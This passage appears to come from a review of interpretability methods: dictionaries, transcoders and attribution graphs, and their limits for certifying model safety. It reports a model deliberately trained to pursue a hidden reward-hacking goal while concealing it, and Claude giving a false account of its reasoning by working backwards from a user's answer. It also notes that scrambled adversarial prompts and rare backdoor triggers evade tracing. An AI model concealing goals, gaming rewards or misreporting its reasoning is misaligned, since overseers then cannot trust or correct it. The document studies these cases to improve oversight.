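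Researchers tested completeness by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, one at a time. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary of 768 had nothing like it. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already represented.

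Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on the features' directions. It approximated the directions of 49,152 features with a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using about four per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from exact. The study covered two small models, and its dictionaries were smaller than those for Claude or GPT-4.

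They explain composite features with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can give each of the nine combinations its own feature, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, as it favoured a separate feature for Portuguese tax forms.

The result also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order. Each pair differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. An algorithm then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize their overall similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same partner, with a cosine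 similarity of at least 0.7.

In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between training runs. The figure was 42% for 32,000 features on a small Pythia model, and when the researchers trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features had good labels, so a single training run misses concepts that another would have found. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries got larger. The instability also depends partly on design, since the older ReLU dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap with ReLU on smaller GPT-2 dictionaries.

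This instability may also matter less than it seems from the percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the information that reconstruction and prediction depend on. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare words or spellings. As a group, they also tend to occupy the same region of activation space in each run. For example, two dictionaries may contain pairs of features that span the same plane but point in different directions within it.

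This is good news for anyone who wants a broad description of a model, but less so for a safety inspector. A backdoor trigger could easily be a rare string of characters, so an inspector would need to know whether the unstable features that don't matter on average could matter when that string appears.

### Repairs and replies

One response is to let general and specific features exist side by side. Ameisen and colleagues call present dictionaries "flat" and think the field probably needs hierarchical ones. The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka autoencoder should in principle discourage absorption. If the inner dictionary contains a "starts with S" feature but has no room for a "short" feature, the S feature has to fire on "short" too, or the inner reconstruction will be worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe designs in which a general feature gates more specific ones.

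The Matryoshka design addresses the right cause, but it doesn't guarantee that the features it finds are the true ones. In the artificial-data test by Korznikov and colleagues, it recovered fewer than a tenth of the features. It found slightly more of the moderately common ones than similar designs did, but missed some of the most common. The four versions that Chanin found hard to rank were also Matryoshka autoencoders, so researchers trying to improve this design may struggle to tell when they have succeeded.

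Another response is to group related features by hand. On a prompt containing the word "Digital", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The model was forming an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered, and they treated the three features as one unit. None of the automated methods they tried produced all the groups they needed. Grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. The right group can also change from one prompt to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

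One reply is that nobody should have expected a single correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Leask and colleagues, who are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. This is sensible for most research. Six features and nine features can both describe the coloured shapes exactly, so arguing about which is correct may be a waste of time.

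### What a certificate needs from features

The choice of dictionary matters more when someone wants to claim that a model contains no dangerous feature. Suppose blue squares are the danger. An inspector with the nine-feature dictionary will find a feature for blue squares. An inspector using the six-feature dictionary on the same model will find "blue" and "square", which are both harmless, and could truthfully report that no feature represents a blue square. A list of harmless features therefore isn't enough to certify a model, even if every label is accurate. The certificate also has to rule out dangerous combinations of features, and its conclusion has to hold when the dictionary changes.

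Certification also needs a measured miss rate for every feature it relies on. Ordinary research can do without one. Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels let them identify significant structure, and a researcher who doubts a label can test it by changing the feature and watching what happens. If the label is wrong, the researcher has wasted an experiment. But when an inspector treats an inactive feature as a sign of safety, nothing prompts them to check whether the feature missed something.

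Random testing measures misses from absorption poorly because they are concentrated in particular cases. As with a rare plot, a random sample may never include the case that matters. To find the S feature's miss deliberately, testers would have to think of trying "short", or check every specific feature that might have absorbed the general one.

Other people would also have to be able to repeat the inspection. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions. They stress that a fragile claim may still be true. If two auditors each trained their own dictionary on Llama 3 8B, as Paulo and Belrose did, most of the features in one dictionary would have no close match in the other. If the auditors shared a dictionary, both inspections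 would have the same gaps. If they used separate ones, they would have to compare their conclusions about the model's behaviour instead of their lists of features.

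## How transcoders and attribution graphs trace a model's steps

Even a dictionary of correctly labelled features would not explain how a model reaches an answer. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, for example, Templeton and colleagues found five features that mattered but not how they were connected. To trace the connections, researchers must measure how much one feature activates another. This is difficult with sparse autoencoders because the model's MLP layers sit between the features.

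### Imitating a layer's computation

An MLP neuron's response to one feature depends on which other features are active. Suppose two features have activities a and b, and a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1). Raising a from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 if b is 1, but changes nothing if b is 0. A feature typically acts through many neurons, so researchers can measure its effect on a later feature in one text and still not know its effect in the next.

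*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on one text, which might reveal that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. The experiment wouldn't reveal whether English surnames do the same, or whether Polish surnames have this effect in every text.

Their solution was the transcoder, which has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It takes the input x of an MLP layer, computes the feature activities fᵢ(x) as an autoencoder does, and predicts the layer's output:

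T(x) = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Because the transcoder does the layer's job, researchers can trace the computation through its features and ignore the neurons. Feature i adds fᵢ(x) · dᵢ to the residual stream, and a feature j in a later layer reads the stream with its encoder weights eⱼ. On the same token, the direct contribution of i to j is therefore

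fᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the text, while the second is a fixed number that we can calculate from the transcoders' weights without running the model. If the contribution passes through an attention head, it also depends on the head's attention weight on the first token and on how the head's matrix M transforms dᵢ.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this with blind case studies, in which they tried to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the strongest contributions came from features for a semicolon at the current token and for an opening bracket, a surname and a year at earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the activating texts, they found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because they guessed before looking, this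 is better evidence than a plausible explanation of examples they had already read.

The new target seems to have few drawbacks. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders balanced accuracy and sparsity at least as well as sparse autoencoders did. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features had a recognisable meaning. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar result for the image generator FLUX.1, where transcoders matched or modestly outperformed sparse autoencoders in all six comparisons.

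### One dictionary across all layers

Traces can get long when each layer has a separate transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. Each feature mainly strengthened the concept and passed it on. If the dictionary had lacked any of them, the trace would have broken off there.

In March 2025 they introduced a method based on the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write x(ℓ) for the stream at layer ℓ and E(ℓ) for the encoder weights there. The feature activities are

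a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

The CLT then predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up what the features at every layer k, from 1 to ℓ, write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) · a(k)

The matrix D(k→ℓ) contains the directions in which features at layer k write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(C · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here y(ℓ) is the true MLP output, ‖dᵢ‖ is the combined length of all the directions of feature i, and C is a constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features.

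On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT replaced the whole chain with features in the first layer. To shorten chains like this, the researchers accepted the risk that a CLT might also skip steps the original model takes.

Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 features were active on each token. They estimated that training a CLT with 5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 9B would take roughly 3,800 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. A well-funded academic group could afford that, though it would be a significant expense.

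### A copy of the model for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with the CLT's features in place of its MLP layers. It is easier to read than the original, but its errors build up from layer to layer, and in tests on a smaller model it chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. When the two choose differently, the replacement model's steps explain an answer that the original didn't give.

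Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original model and record its activations. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations, keeping both at their recorded values. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

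Freezing these parts makes the rest of the arithmetic simple. Apart from each feature's own threshold, everything left is linear, so researchers can divide a feature's activation exactly among its causes. The attribution graph records this division. An edge from a source s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source. The number w(s→t) adds up every route by which the source's output can reach the target's encoder weights, either along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads.

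The edges into a feature add up to its score, and the feature fires if that score exceeds its threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Dallas feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature. A feature for states has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.2, and the error corrections contribute −0.4. The Texas feature's score is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.2) − 0.4 = 2.2. If its threshold is 1, it fires with an activity of 2.2, most of which comes from the Dallas feature.

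Besides the active features, the graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the likely next tokens, and the errors. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what information a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first one.

### Pruning, grouping and testing

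A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the edges' signs and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. They put these scaled edges in a matrix N. A path's strength is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. The matrix N² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, N³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

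B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes", as they did with the three features for "Digital". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work. The simplified diagrams in Anthropic's papers show supernodes, so they depend on human judgment as well as calculation.

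A finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the local replacement model. To test it, researchers change one supernode's features in the original model, often by setting them to the negative of their normal values. They check whether later features and the answer change as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of these changes, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. They relied most on changes in the model's answers, because the experiment's design guarantees some of the predicted changes in features.

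### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model computes the last digit and the rough size of the answer at the same time, along separate paths.

| Step | Last-digit path | Rough-size path |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | One is near 36, the other near 60 |
| Look up the combination | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | A number near 36 plus one near 60 |
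| Describe the sum | It ends in 5 | It is near 92 |

The two results together then activate features for a sum ending in 95, and the model writes "95". A path of intermediate precision also contributes. The rough estimate is off by three, but numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from the right answer is enough to pick it out.

The middle step is necessary because a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" straight from the two numbers. A feature's score is the sum of a contribution from each number, so its scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same total as its scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two scores are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so a feature that fired for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The lookup features, which work like entries in a memorised addition table, provide this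 middle step.

The researchers tested the diagram by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly unchanged. The model then confidently answered 98. One speculative explanation is that, without the 6, the model added the 9 to itself and got 18, which ends in 8.

By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should leave 6 + 6 = 12 and produce 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report this result and warn readers to take "such numerology" with a grain of salt. Both experiments changed the last digit and kept the 9 in the tens place, which supports the claim that the paths are separate. But nobody has explained what the last-digit path does when half of its input is missing.

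Further tests also fit the diagram. Suppressing the rough-size features for either number weakened the rough-size path but not the last-digit path. Suppressing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still had the rough size but not the last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools, but the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. A model can learn to explain addition from explanations in its training text, separately from how it learns to add.

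The strongest evidence for the lookup features comes from texts that aren't arithmetic problems. One lookup feature fired just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup features for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

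### Recalling facts and planning rhymes

The same method can answer the kind of question that the Kobe Bryant prompt left open. Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", and Dallas also connected directly to Austin.

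To check the two-step path, the researchers swapped the Texas features for California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some required stronger changes. If Claude had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state in the middle should have made little difference.

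The poetry result was more surprising. The researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme when it reached the last word.

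These features also influenced earlier words in the line. The rabbit features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, Claude rewrote the line to end in "habit". In a test with 25 random poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the matching word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have lacked the right features.

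Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude uses some of the same steps in different languages. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, much the same features were central to its answer each time. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. This worked only when they activated the synonym features about four times as strongly as usual.

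### Hallucination and false reasoning

In conversations with a user, Claude's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics switch them off. Claude says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognise, it says it can't find a record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named a sport, sometimes chess.

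This mechanism may explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because Claude recognised his name even though it couldn't name his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

But this account is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names did not make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the changes that did work had to be much larger than the features' normal activity.

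The researchers also compared Claude's written reasoning with its internal computation on two kinds of maths problem. One required the square root of 0.64, and the graph indicated that Claude did work out the root of 64. The other required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by five, and Claude can't calculate that cosine in its head. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but according to the graph it got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by five.

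If this explanation is right and Claude is working backwards, changing the user's answer should change Claude's answer too. Claude's answer consistently changed with the user's on the cosine problem, but on the square root problem Claude kept reaching the correct result. This check doesn't depend on features, so outsiders could repeat it using only the prompts. Still, the examples were artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find.

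### A model with a hidden goal

The last case study was about a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. They gave it documents about an invented study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them.

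Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate CLT on this model and found a feature that represents the flaws. When they gave the model 100 short messages in chat format, the feature was active on all of them, whatever the topic. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem. This is consistent with the model applying the goal whenever it acts as an assistant.

They then suppressed this feature and several related ones. One of the supposed flaws was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The probability that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In another conversation, about law schools, the share of answers ending with advice to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share ending with advice to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

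By contrast, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient mainly because cooking features promoted it directly, so training had also built a habit that mostly bypassed the hidden goal. But suppressing the flaw features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The experiment is encouraging for safety inspections, but it was an easy case. The researchers already knew about the goal, and the model had learned it from documents that described it explicitly. A goal that emerged gradually in training might not have a feature with such a recognisable label.

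### How often the method succeeds

Researchers now had tested accounts of how a deployed model performs specific computations, which a list of features could not provide. For example, there is evidence that Claude works out "Texas" on the way to "Austin", because replacing Texas with California at that intermediate step produces "Sacramento". The work is also quick once the CLT exists. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, although testing takes longer.

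The researchers also estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. That rate is good for scientists, who can choose their examples, but an inspector can't choose, because the prompt that matters for safety may be among the other three-quarters.

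Some failures result from freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question asking what year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features for the letter B in the prompt. It did not show how Claude identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step worked by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to.

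The method has also had limited success in describing computations that hold for every text. The fixed weights between features did reveal general structure in how the model adds numbers. For example, lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features for numbers ending in 5. Elsewhere, Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to interpret. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, from which researchers can learn nothing about the model's behaviour.

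### Open tools and replications

Anthropic's experiments used private models, so outsiders could not check them directly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the method. Two of the company's research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the software. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lets anyone create a graph without programming. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that the software can trace models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools.

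Other groups wrote their own versions. In a joint review with colleagues from several organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that the nonprofit EleutherAI released a separate library and that the company Goodfire used the method to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. By the time of the review, users had created more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Replications confirmed many of the original findings, although the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku. They also confirmed that CLTs generally perform better than separate transcoders for each layer, though not dramatically.

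The same review raises a doubt about the addition example. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs show only a collection of lookup features. The reviewers think transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometric structure. They call the graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model computes a particular sum but don't directly show its general method for addition.

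*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One test asked the models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many mistakes.

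The poetry result did not replicate as well. The larger Qwen-3 models completed more than half of 985 couplets with a proper rhyme and often identified a rhyme ahead of time. But Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the planned word shaped the rest of the line the way "rabbit" had in Haiku. So planning in simple sentences seems to occur in more than one family of models, but planning a whole line of verse may depend on the model.

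By 2026 the public tools covered larger models and more types of model. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists transcoders for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another open library for training CLTs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a Gemma model that also takes images. Neuronpedia now uses tools from the research group OpenMOSS to offer graphs that also trace attention. These graphs could help with cases like the multiple-choice question.

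## Whether an attribution graph shows the model's own mechanism

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, and the faithfulness premise is that the original model gets its answer by the same steps. Researchers can check this premise only indirectly, because they have no list of the original model's steps to compare with the graph.

### Same results, different steps

Correct answers don't reveal the method behind them, as the network that does modular addition shows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this point to transcoders, which researchers often judge by how well their outputs match the original model's.

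Transcoders are held to a stricter standard than this, because they are trained to match the model's activity at every layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to requiring a copy of a sorting program to match the original's memory after each step, which probably forces the copy to use the same algorithm. But Olah also built a small example in which a transcoder matches a layer's output using a different mechanism from the layer's own.

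The layer in this example takes a list of numbers and replaces each with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists found the same solution. Olah then repeated one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that list, because using one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty. The original layer processes this list the same way as any other.

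Suppose the new feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to the first three outputs. On the repeated list it computes 3 − 2 = 1, the correct output. If the first number falls to 0.5, the feature computes 0.5 and lowers all three outputs, whereas the original layer would lower only the first. A researcher who studied the transcoder would think that the original layer had memorised the list, and would mispredict how that layer handles similar lists.

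A CLT can go wrong in more ways because it can skip steps. On the prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforcing each other through later layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the CLT's shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism.

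*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a small network whose steps the researchers knew. The network takes two pairs of inputs. Its first layer computes whether the inputs within each pair differ, and its second computes whether this is true of both pairs. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce the results using only first-layer features, which makes the network appear to reach its final answer in one step.

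The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the combined length of a feature's directions. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while four separate features that each write with length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off for each feature, so one very active feature that writes to every layer incurs a much smaller penalty than several features that do the work in stages.

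The two kinds of transcoder can also give different accounts of real models. When Gemma 2 2B recites a common software licence, separate transcoders suggest that general grammar features help to choose the next word, with some memorisation on top. The CLT suggests that the model has simply memorised the text. Nobody knows which account is right, and they lead to different predictions about how the model would handle a licence it had never seen.

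### How closely the replacement matches

Anthropic's researchers measured the mismatch in several ways. The simplest is to run the full replacement model without corrections and compare its most likely next token with the original's. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, using short passages on which the original predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest CLT for this model, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of the passages. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they left out the easy tokens.

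*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still gives a match rate of about 50% when a CLT replaces every MLP layer. The rate can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from the memory tasks it studies. A high match rate for one model on one set of prompts therefore doesn't carry over to other models or prompts.

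The CLT's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even though that CLT had three times as many features and used 235 per token. The two training runs differed in other ways, but the more capable model was clearly harder to imitate. In the full replacement model, the CLT also receives slightly wrong input, a kind of input that was not in its training data.

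An attribution graph represents unexplained activity as error nodes, and two scores measure how much these nodes matter. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the answer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through no error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because one error node on a path disqualifies the whole path.

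Ameisen and colleagues show a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. We would expect a gap of this size if errors supplied a fifth of the input at every step, because 64% of the influence would avoid them over two steps and 41% over four.

Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. Their completeness is almost the same as the CLT's, but their paths tend to be longer. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. The replacement score therefore rises when a CLT shortens paths, even if it does so by skipping steps the model takes.

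Newer designs have raised the scores a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* chooses the most active features across all layers, instead of a fixed number in each layer. With 360 features active per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts.

Researchers lose more of the explanation when they prune a graph to make it readable. Ameisen and colleagues show the cost for one prompt about an acronym:

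| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 removes about three-quarters of the graph and lowers completeness by 0.17. That is worthwhile for someone who wants to find the main steps, but an inspector would have to worry about the 30% of the input that comes from errors and pruned nodes. The simplified diagrams in Anthropic's papers leave out still more, and the researchers deliberately didn't measure how much. These diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem".

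Even a perfect score would not establish faithfulness, because both scores count any feature as an explanation. The feature for the memorised list in Olah's example would receive a perfect score.

### What the interventions test

Changing the original model gives more direct evidence. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activity of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph had assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers, was 0.72, so the graph's ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking of the real effects (0.72² = 0.52). Few pairs with a large predicted influence showed no effect, so a large influence in the graph is a fairly good sign of a real effect.

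The design of such experiments guarantees some of this agreement, though. In a graph where feature A excites B and B excites C, researchers measure B by applying the CLT's encoder weights to the model's residual stream. When they remove A's direction from the stream, B's score falls by an amount they could have calculated from the two features' weights, whether or not the original model uses anything like B. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct connections are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. The effects on C and on the answer do test the graph, because the model's own layers have to transmit them.

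A broader test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because with a similarity of 0.8, even the best rescaling would leave 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared change unexplained.

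The differences grew considerably over further layers. The predicted direction of a change gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size could be very wrong. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and worse on size. As with absorption, using a larger dictionary to improve coverage makes another premise harder to satisfy.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the successful experiments on rhymes and state capitals. The most likely explanation is that those experiments tested coarser claims. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features and checked whether the effects went in the predicted direction. They also tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The claim that Claude works out "Texas" on the way to "Austin" can be true even if there is a lot of error in the individual connections.

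The replacement model's errors may undermine a safety claim. To establish that a feature has no effect on a decision, an inspector needs to accurately predict small effects many layers later, where the replacement model is least reliable. Ameisen and colleagues write that they should ideally be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, but that their present tests are much coarser.

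### What the graphs miss

Some graphs fail more obviously. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in text with scrambled letters and capitals, for an office macro that searches for passwords. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

Ameisen and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the prompt is very unlike the text they trained the CLT on. But people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose, so the method is weakest on a kind of input that inspectors especially need to understand. The problem also extends beyond scrambled text. Lindsey and colleagues say in their joint review that error nodes block the tracing of important steps in many cases.

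An attribution graph also normally leaves out inactive features, but sometimes the important event is that one feature has suppressed another. When Claude invents an answer, for example, the explanation includes whatever switched off its "can't answer" features. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from.

For hallucinations, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" narrowed the search for relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when someone can think of the right comparison. If a model helps with a harmful request because something suppressed its refusal features, an inspector who sees only the active features may not know there is anything to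 compare.

The frozen attention weights cause the third gap. Consider the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the last, which shows little more than that Claude copied the name. It leaves out the more interesting part, which is that Claude copied that word because "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time. Researchers had already explained this mechanism, called induction, in much smaller models, so on this prompt the new method was arguably a step backwards. The graph for the multiple-choice question about the Second World War has the same fault.

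### Tracing where attention comes from

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. An attention head decides how strongly one token should attend to another by computing a score from the residual stream at both. If the stream at the first token is a sum of features with activities aᵢ and directions vᵢ, and the stream at the second is a sum with activities bⱼ and directions uⱼ, the score is

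Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ · (vᵢ · W uⱼ)

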